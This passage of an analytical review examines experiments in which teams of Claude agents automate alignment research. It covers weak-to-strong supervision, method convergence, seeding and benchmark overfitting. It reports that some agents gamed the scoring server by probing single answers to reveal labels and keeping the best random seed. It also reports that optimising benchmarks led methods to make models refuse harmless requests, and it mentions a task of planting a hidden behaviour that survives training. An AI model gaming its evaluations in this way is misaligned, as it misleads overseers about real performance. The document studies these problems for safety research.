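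The per-agent figure makes the result look worse than it is. Each team writes one proposal regardless of size, so both scores describe 50 proposals, and there is no reason to expect the total to grow in proportion to team size. If size made no difference, the score per agent would still fall to 0.44. The experiment suggests that adding agents to a discussion is a poor way to get more varied proposals, but it doesn't test what happens when each agent writes its own.

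Different ideas on one topic still have similar embeddings, so a score of about 3 also doesn't mean the 50 teams had only three ideas. If the 50 ideas were all different but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score would be only about 5.8. The scores are more useful for comparing teams than for counting ideas.

#### Juniors, experts and leaders

Chen, Tong and colleagues also compared five types of team, each given different instructions about who the agents were and how they should work together. The table gives the Vendi score for all 1,000 proposals, the Vendi score for the 50 proposals on each topic, averaged over topics, and the average quality score out of 10.

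| Type of team | Vendi score, all topics together | Average Vendi score within a topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers with no leader | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| A senior leader and junior members | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers with no separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

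The flat teams of juniors scored 74% higher than the interdisciplinary experts when all the topics were pooled. But the pooled score also rises when a team's proposals differ more from one topic to the next. Within a single topic, which is closer to agents working on one alignment problem, the juniors scored 25% higher.

The difference is visible in the proposals' titles. On neuroscience, the experts kept combining models at several scales, changes in the connections between brain cells, and medical uses. The juniors' topics included attention, memory replay and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. Across all topics, the experts' 924 titles contained 729 different words, while the juniors' 632 titles contained 958.

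The experts' proposals scored higher for novelty (8.02 against 6.48) even though they were more alike, and the juniors' scored higher for being workable (7.95 against 6.42). DeepSeek-V3 scored 60 proposals from each type of team. Its scores may reflect how expert a proposal sounded, so the small difference in overall quality may not be real.

In the teams with a leader, the leader assigned topics and the other agents mostly stayed within them. These agents opened by agreeing with or building on an earlier comment in about 61% of discussions, and with an objection in fewer than 1%. The final proposals tended to combine the topics the leader had named at the start.

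Seniority alone doesn't explain the lack of variety. In a test where agents spoke as equals, senior researchers scored slightly higher for variety than juniors, at 3.02 against 2.89 within a topic. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows a discussion only when it comes with hierarchy. That is plausible, but their results for teams of senior researchers with no separate roles are inconsistent. One experiment gives these teams a score of 3.09 within a topic, which would make them the most varied of the five types, while a comparison with mixed-model teams implies 1.66, which would make them the least varied.

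#### Does communication cause the convergence?

Dense communication, in which every agent reads everything the others write, could narrow a discussion because an early suggestion can influence every agent's next contribution. This differs from the Zollman effect, in which agents react to the same unlucky experimental results, because here they react only to one another's opinions.

Chen, Tong and colleagues tried two ways of limiting communication between agents, and conclude from the results that dense communication speeds up convergence. When agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, the discussion began with more variety. When small subgroups talked separately, agents kept criticising one another's ideas for longer.

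In their later tests, however, more communication didn't consistently mean less variety in the final proposals. With senior researcher personas, teams that could see everything throughout scored 3.13 for variety within a topic. Teams that began by writing separately scored 2.67 and were less varied on all 20 topics. With junior personas, the two arrangements were about equal (2.24 and 2.20). GPT-5.1 teams scored 2.82 with full visibility and 2.53 when they began separately, although another form of open discussion scored only 1.66. The way agents communicate can therefore have a large effect on variety.

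Chen, Tong and colleagues go further and claim that the structure of the interaction causes the collapse more than any shortcoming of the model does. The best evidence is that changing only the structure can change the result substantially. When they compared teams with and without a leader at three temperatures, structure explained 42% of the variation in scores and temperature explained 14%.

But the Vendi scores compare proposals from teams that never communicated with one another. Their proposals were alike because the teams had the same model, topic and instructions. Discussion within a team can make it more likely to settle on the model's usual answer, but doesn't explain why that answer is the same for every team. The improvement from mixing companies' models also suggests that the model matters.

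It is harder to tell from these experiments how much models differ. Chen, Tong and colleagues report that interdisciplinary teams of GPT-5.1 scored 46% lower than the same teams of DeepSeek-V3. But they used a DeepSeek-V3 score of 3.09 for this comparison, while elsewhere they give 2.20 for its interdisciplinary teams. With junior personas, the two models scored about the same.

#### Discussion without experiments

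The agents in these discussions proposed experiments but didn't run any, so a team could agree on a weak idea without ever finding out it was weak. Agents that test their ideas get information from outside the discussion. A bad result might force them to abandon an idea they all liked, but a good result might draw them all to the same idea.

Si and colleagues also tested something similar, giving models the results of earlier experiments without retraining them. In each round, the model had to improve on some of the successful ideas and propose entirely new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving.

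Settling on one idea early did not hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the mathematics task. It found early on that a simpler training method beat the standard one, and it used that finding in every later round. It reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 60.0% for GPT-5, and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem.

On the language model task, much larger improvements were possible. The best AI solution, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The leading human solution on a public leaderboard took less than 2.1 minutes.

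## Did AI agents converge when set to work on a single alignment problem?

In the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for days on one alignment problem. Unlike the agents in those discussions, they tested their ideas, and every attempt was scored automatically. The copies converged when they all started from the same place, but kept pursuing different ideas when people gave each one its own direction.

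### A strong student and a weak teacher

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model represents people in a future where they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If the strong model simply copies the weak model's labels, it will learn the mistakes in them too. Researchers hope that imperfect labels are enough to bring out abilities the strong model already has.

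In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with four billion. Both are tiny by current standards, which kept each training run under two hours.

The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), measures how far a method moves the student from the teacher's level towards the level it would reach with correct labels:

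$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}} .$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

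Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents then got the same problem, along with code for those methods. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code with the others and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, including the training runs.

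The people were tuning existing methods while the agents could design new ones, so these two scores aren't a fair comparison of their inventiveness. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test set no longer gave an unbiased measure of their methods. Some trained many versions of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic reports that it disqualified the cheating it detected, but scoring many attempts on one test inflates the best result even without cheating.

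### With and without separate directions

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents each. They gave each agent in the "directed" team a different research direction, kept short and vague. One was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without labels. Another agent was directed to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to reweight the training data. The "undirected" agents all got the same prompt and no individual direction.

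Claude sorted the ideas into the eleven method families, and the researchers tracked each team's variety by the entropy of its active agents across those families. They left out the late stages, when fewer than five agents were still running.

The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), and their entropy collapsed. The directed team avoided this, improved faster and finished with a higher score. But the undirected team scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score. Its gain over the human score was roughly 60% of the directed team's, so even a narrow search was productive.

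The experiment's design caused part of the difference in entropy. An agent told to use interpretability tools will probably begin in the "model internals" family, so the directed team would have started out spread across families regardless of the agents' own habits. The more informative result is that the team stayed spread out, even though its members could read about one another's successes and were free to change direction.

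The highest possible entropy also falls as agents finish, from 3.17 bits with nine agents running to 2.32 with five. That could exaggerate a late decline, but it wouldn't explain why the undirected team's entropy collapsed so early.

Reading the forum may have made the undirected agents converge, but it probably wasn't the only cause. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it. This fits the explanation that copies of a model converge because they have the same starting preferences, although Wen and colleagues describe these development results as preliminary.

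Agents that worked from the pool of ideas also made much less progress. Many of the ideas sounded reasonable but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time. Agents given a vague direction were free to change their plans after a bad result.

### Was it the variety that helped?

Akhbari (2026) argues in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that comparing the two teams isolates the effect of how the agents start, because both teams had the same model, scoring and budget. It does, but a starting direction both separates an agent from the others and gives it a hint from someone who knows the field. The directed team might have done better because of the hints.

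Other control groups could distinguish between these explanations. If nine agents had all received the same human direction and done as well as the directed team, the likely explanation would be the hint. If nine directions written by Claude had worked as well as the human ones, the likely explanation would be variety. Chen and colleagues later found that human-written starting ideas did not improve agents' results on other alignment problems, which gives some reason to doubt that human hints help much in general.

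Wen and colleagues also say that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This counts against the hint explanation, because the researchers' judgement of what would work can't have been guiding those agents well. It also supports trying unpromising directions when each attempt takes few resources. A research lead who kept only the most promising directions would have missed these successes, though someone still had to think of the directions first.

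Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls proposing the directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", but people also picked the problem, built the datasets, removed shortcuts from them and defined the score. He is right that people supplied the variety, so the experiment is stronger evidence that agents can pursue a varied set of directions than that they can come up with such a set themselves.

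### How different were the methods?

One of the more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.93, had four steps:

1. Look inside the strong model for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels.
2. Compare the choices this pattern implies with the weak teacher's labels, and train mostly on examples where the two agree.
3. Make small random changes to the student, and move it towards those that make its choices more confident and less dependent on which reply comes first.
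4. Repeat the process with 16 random seeds and combine the predictions.

This method could belong to at least four of the eleven families: model internals, confidence weighting, evolutionary methods and ensembles. Claude had to choose one, so the entropy figures depend on which ingredient it considered central. If agents in different families borrowed from one another through the forum, as the system encouraged them to, their methods could also have become more alike without any fall in entropy.

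The method looks like a collection of tricks, and Wen and colleagues checked whether the agents were improving their scores just by adding more. Methods did become more complex at first, but later the scores kept rising while complexity hardly changed.

A second method, "Overlap Density", scored 0.75. It trains the strong model on only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how that model already organises them. For instance, an example ranks higher if it has the same label as others that the model represents similarly.

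Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", meaning one that humans would not have considered, but human researchers had already used the name "overlap density" for the same problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) defined it as the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only a strong model can learn. The weak model labels such examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the strong model can then use them to learn the hard one. The paper also gives a way to find these examples and to choose data sources rich in them.

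The agents' formula for scoring examples differs from that of Shin and colleagues, who first find examples on which the weak model has low confidence and then look for others that resemble them. The agents combined four other signals, including whether neighbouring examples share a label. Their method may well be a new variation, but selecting data by overlap density was not a new goal. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found similar cases, in which an idea that impressed reviewers closely followed earlier work, though the resemblance is easier to spot here because the name is the same.

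If a model tends to present familiar methods as new ones, another copy of it may be a poor judge of how different they are, so Claude's sorting of the ideas may be unreliable. People could test this by sorting a sample of the ideas without knowing which team produced them.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task to two other tasks: judging whether solutions to math problems were correct, and judging whether computer code was correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods.

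| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method's 0.47 on code was still double the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on what the student could predict without training, and the student was much worse at this on code than on mathematics. Other methods that relied on the same ability would probably have failed on code too, which is a practical reason to want different kinds of method even when one already scores well. Self-training, the undirected team's favourite family of methods, also depends on the student's own predictions, so it may have had the same weakness.

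The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems. The method estimates when the weak labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's preferences. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues call this method only one of the top-performing ideas, though Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method" and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) also describes it as the best. It had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the record of 0.97, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their set-up partly caused the poor result, because they measured Sonnet 4's preferences in only one simple way and the signal was too weak to correct many labels. But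 they accept that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

Testing on small models may also have narrowed the search. Directions that used reinforcement learning or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think these directions might work on more capable models. Agents that score every idea on a small model will tend to abandon such directions, even if their starting points differ.

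### Would another team have converged?

Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference between teams could be luck. Wen and colleagues calculated 90% confidence intervals for entropy by resampling the agents within each team. But agents on a team read one another's findings, so they aren't independent, and the intervals can't show how much a second team in the same condition would have differed from the first.

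Repeated runs of the same agent can differ a great deal. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on a programming problem, with no contact between the runs. Each run's best score fell between 68.3 and 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. Each run tended to stay with one kind of solution, and the solutions from all eight runs formed five clusters. A team of nine depends less on luck than a single agent does, since one member's discovery can help everyone, but the whole team's score may then depend on whether someone makes it.

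The five clusters also show that identical agents with the same instructions don't always converge on the same approach. The forum may therefore have contributed more to the undirected team's convergence than the skewed pool of ideas suggests. Running undirected agents without a forum would help test this. The two findings aren't directly comparable, though, because several of the clusters might count as one family under a classification as broad as the one Wen and colleagues used.

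Other evidence suggests that a second team would have behaved much like the first. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes runs with four to six Claude agents. One task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new team also decided that the official score was too easy, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. Another task was to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. Two runs with different Claude models independently chose the same main evidence, which was Claude's share of the changes made to a piece of testing software.

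Convergence has also appeared with a later, more capable model. In *Athanor* (2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours improving a small model's general abilities, a task close to alignment work in its methods but not in its aim. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and never ran a controlled comparison between the collection they chose and another.

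One agent noticed the problem at hour 36 and trained a new model on different data. This model scored about 55, when the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it after one round of experiments. The team's favourite data may have been better. But the team had spent a day and a half refining models built on it, so a new model would probably have scored lower at first even if its data was just as good.

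## Did a narrow search lead to worse alignment methods?

In the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the team that explored more kinds of method got the better result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a much larger experiment. Its agents also converged, but they made progress on every problem, and giving them different starting points didn't help.

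### Ten problems, five agents on each

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures and, for each one, a small open model that exhibited it. The failures included sycophancy, deception, complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page) and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

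Four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing each method they found. The five researchers then repeated the same cycle:

1. Read the survey and the leaderboard, search the web, and rank a few candidate methods.
2. Write up the top choice as a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
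4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Get a score from a separate evaluator, and post the result and the code on a shared forum.

The score combines three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator works out what fraction $c$ of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed. With $k$ benchmarks, the overall score is the geometric mean

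$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k)^{1/k} .$$

A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, while one that closes 90% on two and none on the third scores zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

The team then checked whether the methods worked only on the benchmarks the agents had been optimising. They used a benchmark the agents never saw, larger models, and Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing also improved behaviour in almost all the audits and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times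 as large.

### How narrow was the search?

Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,601 methods the agents proposed by their main way of training the model. Besides supervised fine-tuning, two types were common. Preference optimisation makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. Self-distillation trains a model to reproduce the answers it gives under more favourable conditions, such as when the user isn't pressing it to agree.

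| Alignment failure | Methods | Most common type of training | Share of methods | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | Preference optimisation | 100% | 96% |
| Sycophancy | 216 | Self-distillation | 98% | 26% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 57% |
| Power seeking | 125 | Preference optimisation | 95% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% | 79% |
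| Deception | 162 | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 200 | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 40% |
| Social bias | 169 | Preference optimisation | 61% | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 67% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 39% |

For seven of the ten failures, at least 88% of the methods used the same type of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. The sycophancy agents followed a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues, and the power-seeking agents mostly used direct preference optimisation, a standard technique from the same year. The explanation is plausible because the most common type of training differed between failures. If the agents had a general preference for one type, they would probably have used it for every failure.

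The experiment's design also narrowed the search. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into 30 minutes on one processor. The forum gave agents each other's code so that they could extend it instead of starting again.

The agents could still change methods. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it performed better. The methods for those two failures look more varied in the table because of this switch, which the agents mostly made together.

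The team's other measure, the entropy of the method families, gives a less extreme result. Averaged over the ten runs, evenness stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly. For a failure with eight families, that is 1.5 bits, equivalent to using about 2.8 families equally. Most runs narrowed to a single mechanism partway through, but the agents working on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

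Yet at least 88% of the methods for each of those three failures used one type of training, so how narrow the search looks again depends on how the methods are classified. The reward hacking run is also too short to show a collapse, since it produced only 44 methods and each entropy figure covers a window of 41.

Agents can make progress within one category. Their best sycophancy method used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes, to make its answers less sycophantic, and then trained the model to imitate those answers. This closed 26.4% of the gap, compared with 18.7% in a run that allowed self-distillation but not steering. The agents kept the standard method and improved the answers used for training.

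### Did broader searches do better?

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with their performance. Their evidence is that evenness stayed roughly flat during a run while the score kept improving. This is a weak test because they plot the best score so far, which can only rise or stay level, whatever evenness does.

In the table, failures with more uniform methods tended to have slightly higher scores, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow searches did worse. But the correlation between the last two columns is only 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten failures. The failures also differed in difficulty and used different models, so this rough check could easily miss a real harm from narrowness.

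The agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the exploratory phase was the productive one. However, evenness was only a little higher in that phase, and early gains are normal in any search. Suppose a run has 160 methods whose scores are random draws from one distribution, with no change in variety. On average, the best of the first 40 would be about 98% as good as the best of all 160 if scores were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and about 76% as good if they followed an exponential distribution, where high scores are much rarer. The observed 80% lies between the two.

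As the runs went on, the agents' methods became more complex on every failure, and later methods scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones had little or no advantage, so adding components to a favoured method was not a reliable way to improve it.

Experiments on other machine learning problems have had mixed results on whether variety helps. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among research agents using the same language model, those that explored more diversely tended to get better results, but the agents also differed in other ways, such as how they edited code. A later paper with the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), gave six agents the same tools so that only their search strategies differed, and tested them on 18 tasks. Final performance was significantly associated with converging early and exploring in a focused direction, but not with the diversity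 of an agent's solutions. The later comparison is better controlled, although removing the agents' own tools may have made some of them weaker than usual.

Chen and colleagues also ran a sycophancy team without the forum, so its five agents couldn't see one another's results. It closed 17.1% of the gap over its first 150 methods, compared with 23.3% for the team with the forum. If reading the forum had made the agents converge on poor methods, removing it should have helped. But this was a single run, and the researchers say that repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than the gap between these two teams.

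### Agents against experienced researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The team then turned the ideas into code and tested them with the same small models and scoring.

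On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. For example, the agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks and 26% on sycophancy, while the best human ideas closed 10% and 12%. A team of five agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, or 32 agent-hours in total.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because each researcher submitted a written proposal and could not test or revise it, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. That may only mean that training recipes seldom work before someone has adjusted them.

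Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. One comparison for deception is especially uneven, because Anthropic's summary sets the average for six human ideas (20% of the gap closed) against the average for the best methods from several agent runs (85%). Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

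The comparison is good evidence that a narrow search with plenty of feedback can beat proposals made without any. It doesn't show whether a broader search with the same feedback would have done even better. For that reason, Chen and colleagues see the result as an argument for dividing the work. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would then refine those methods.

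AI judges rated the human ideas as more novel. The judges, three Claude models, searched for earlier work and gave each idea two scores from 1 to 100, one for how different it was from published methods and one for how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it.

| | Difference from published methods | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| Typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |
| Agents' winning methods | 42 | 36 |

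Si, Yang and Hashimoto found the opposite in their experiment, where human reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than people's. One possible reason for the difference is that these agents began from a survey of known methods and had to get results with them. The judges may also have different standards from human reviewers. The agents' winning methods were more novel than their typical ones, which slightly supports the idea that they gained from moving away from the standard approaches.

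People and agents sometimes proposed similar methods. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The person focused on prompts where the model gave in to pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to respond to the truth of the statement. Both proposals built on the same 2024 paper about consistency training. Replacing the agents with people would not necessarily have produced different ideas, because both had read the same literature.

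### Giving each agent a different human idea

Seeding means giving each agent its own starting direction. Chen and colleagues first tested whether starting from a human idea helped by comparing 30 runs that each began from one human idea with 30 in which the agent chose its own direction. The two groups had similar results.

They then tested different starting points within one team, using jailbreaks as the problem. They ran three types of team seven times each. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea that all five agents shared, and some had five ideas, one for each agent. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then improve it, combine it with other methods, or abandon it if something else was clearly better.

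The teams with five ideas began with more variety. Over windows of eleven successive methods, their entropy started at 1.9 bits (about 3.7 effective families), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8) for the teams with one shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a window with ten methods from one family and one from another.

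Neither type of seeding improved the results. The teams without any human idea had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

This is better evidence than the April comparison because it has seven teams of each type instead of one. It shows that agents who start with different ideas don't necessarily stay varied when they can see one another's scores and switch methods. But every team's search became narrow, so it doesn't show how a team that stayed varied would have done. Testing that would require keeping the agents from converging, for example by reserving each method family for one agent.

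### Rejecting ideas that are too familiar

Chen and colleagues also tried to push the agents away from familiar methods throughout a run. In two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a model only if a Claude Sonnet 5 judge rated its proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Otherwise, the agent had to propose something else.

| | Sycophancy, ordinary run | Sycophancy, with filter | Power seeking, ordinary run | Power seeking, with filter |
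|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Gap closed on the benchmarks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Behaviour in audits | better | only just better than untrained | better | much better |

The higher ratings are expected, because the filter rejected any method the judge rated 60 or below. But the agents still found methods that passed the filter and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. The ordinary runs had therefore not found all the good methods, even among those Claude could think of.

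The audit results are more mixed. On power seeking, the unusual method scored no better than the ordinary one on the benchmarks but made the model much safer in open-ended conversations. On sycophancy, the unusual method scored clearly higher on the benchmark, but the model behaved worse in audits than one trained with the ordinary method.

Some of this could be luck, because there was only one filtered run for each failure. Other sycophancy runs, in which the team changed what the agents could read, closed between 17.1% and 29.4% of the gap over 150 methods. The 34% is only slightly above that range.

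The filter also did nothing to make the agents choose different methods from each other. They could all have switched to the same unusual method, leaving the search as narrow as before.

### Why did seeding help in April but not in August?

Directing agents to different parts of the search space seemed to help on weak-to-strong supervision but made no difference on jailbreaks. No experiment has established why, so the following explanations are conjectures.

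The type of guidance may matter. In August, each agent got a complete proposal and had to implement it before trying anything else, whereas the April directions were vague. This fits Wen and colleagues' earlier finding that agents did much worse with specific ideas. Such ideas may take up an agent's time without giving it a reason to stay in a different area.

The ideas may also have been too weak for the agents to keep pursuing them. The best human idea for jailbreaks closed only 10% of the gap, so an agent that started from a human idea would soon see better methods on the leaderboard. Many of the April directions, by contrast, led to methods that worked.

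A third possibility is that the August agents already had enough guidance. They all began with a survey of published methods, and a human idea may add little for an agent that has just read one. The April agents had only background knowledge and code for a few earlier methods. In a sycophancy run without internet access, supplying the survey raised the result from 20.7% to 29.4%, though this again compares single runs. The August agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, which may be better at choosing its own direction than the Claude Opus 4.6 used in April.

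The problems differed as well. *FML-bench* (2026) found that greedy search, which keeps building on the best result so far, tends to do better when there are many ways to improve, while broader search tends to do better when improvements are rare. There may be many ways to improve jailbreak defences, because researchers have already published several effective ones that agents can combine. Improvements may be rarer in weak-to-strong supervision, since earlier methods did poorly on it even after people had tuned them. If so, agents should explore more widely on problems where known methods work poorly.

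The agents' workflow could also have made the seeds' influence fade faster in August. Each new attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what the agent had already tried. An agent that rereads the leaderboard before every attempt may be less committed to its original direction than one that has been developing that direction continuously.

Finally, the April result may have been luck. Repeating the experiment with seven teams of each type would test this. Giving vague directions to new jailbreak teams would test whether the type of guidance matters.

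### What can a benchmark score leave out?

A score measures how good a method is by some standard, but it doesn't show how good the untried methods would have been. When a team's score stops rising, the team may have found the best available method, or it may have missed a better one.

Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches on larger models, with twelve agents trying to correct ten failures at once. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best method appeared on the third day, and none of the next 112 submissions, made over 80 hours, beat it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The model could therefore become much safer by the audit's standard, but it is unclear whether it could do so without becoming less helpful. The team says a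 method that does both may well exist.

Scores can also make a poor method look successful. To find out why their methods worked outside the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran teams that optimised only one benchmark. A prompt injection team closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it optimised. Its best method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap on two others that tested the same failure in different ways. The negative figure means the method made the model worse on that benchmark.

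But the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, another unseen benchmark and the one that the main experiment held out for prompt injection. If the researchers had relied on InjecAgent alone, they would have concluded that the method worked well in general. Success on one held-out test is therefore limited evidence that a method has corrected the underlying failure.

Three jailbreak teams of eight agents gave a similar result on a larger scale. Each team optimised a different benchmark, and together they proposed 1,188 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But when Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three measures the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

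Many of the highest-scoring methods simply made the model refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without that check, the agents would have had a strong reason to converge on refusal, because doing so would have kept raising their scores.

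These runs suggest that varied tests can matter more than varied ideas. More than a thousand proposals produced no method that worked beyond its own benchmark. Agents that had to improve several benchmarks at once did find such methods, even though most of their methods were of one type. The geometric mean helped by giving no credit to a method that left any benchmark unimproved.

A higher score may not mean a safer model, even with several benchmarks. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Lower audit ratings are better.

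| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The benchmarks may have been unable to distinguish a good method from an excellent one, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. The gains may also continue past that point but be too small to detect with four methods per failure. If the benchmarks were the limit, the agents spent much of their time on refinements that made no difference to safety, and could have explored other approaches without losing much.

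The capability check could also reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The methods selected for all ten failures passed it, even though they lowered scores on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. If one type of training tends to cause this damage, a team that uses it for nearly every method will have few alternatives to compare it with.

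The researchers found all of these problems because they had other tests to run. For hard-to-supervise tasks, where there may be no such tests, Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

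## Which approaches to alignment would automated research leave out, and would it matter?

In the April and August experiments, people chose the problems and the agents chose only the methods. Research can use varied methods and still leave out whole questions, especially those whose answers are hard to score.

### From scored problems to matters of judgement

A computer can score solutions to weak-to-strong supervision, so the problem is outcome-gradable, but Wen and colleagues point out that most current alignment research isn't. They could calculate a score only because they had the correct labels and withheld them from the agents.

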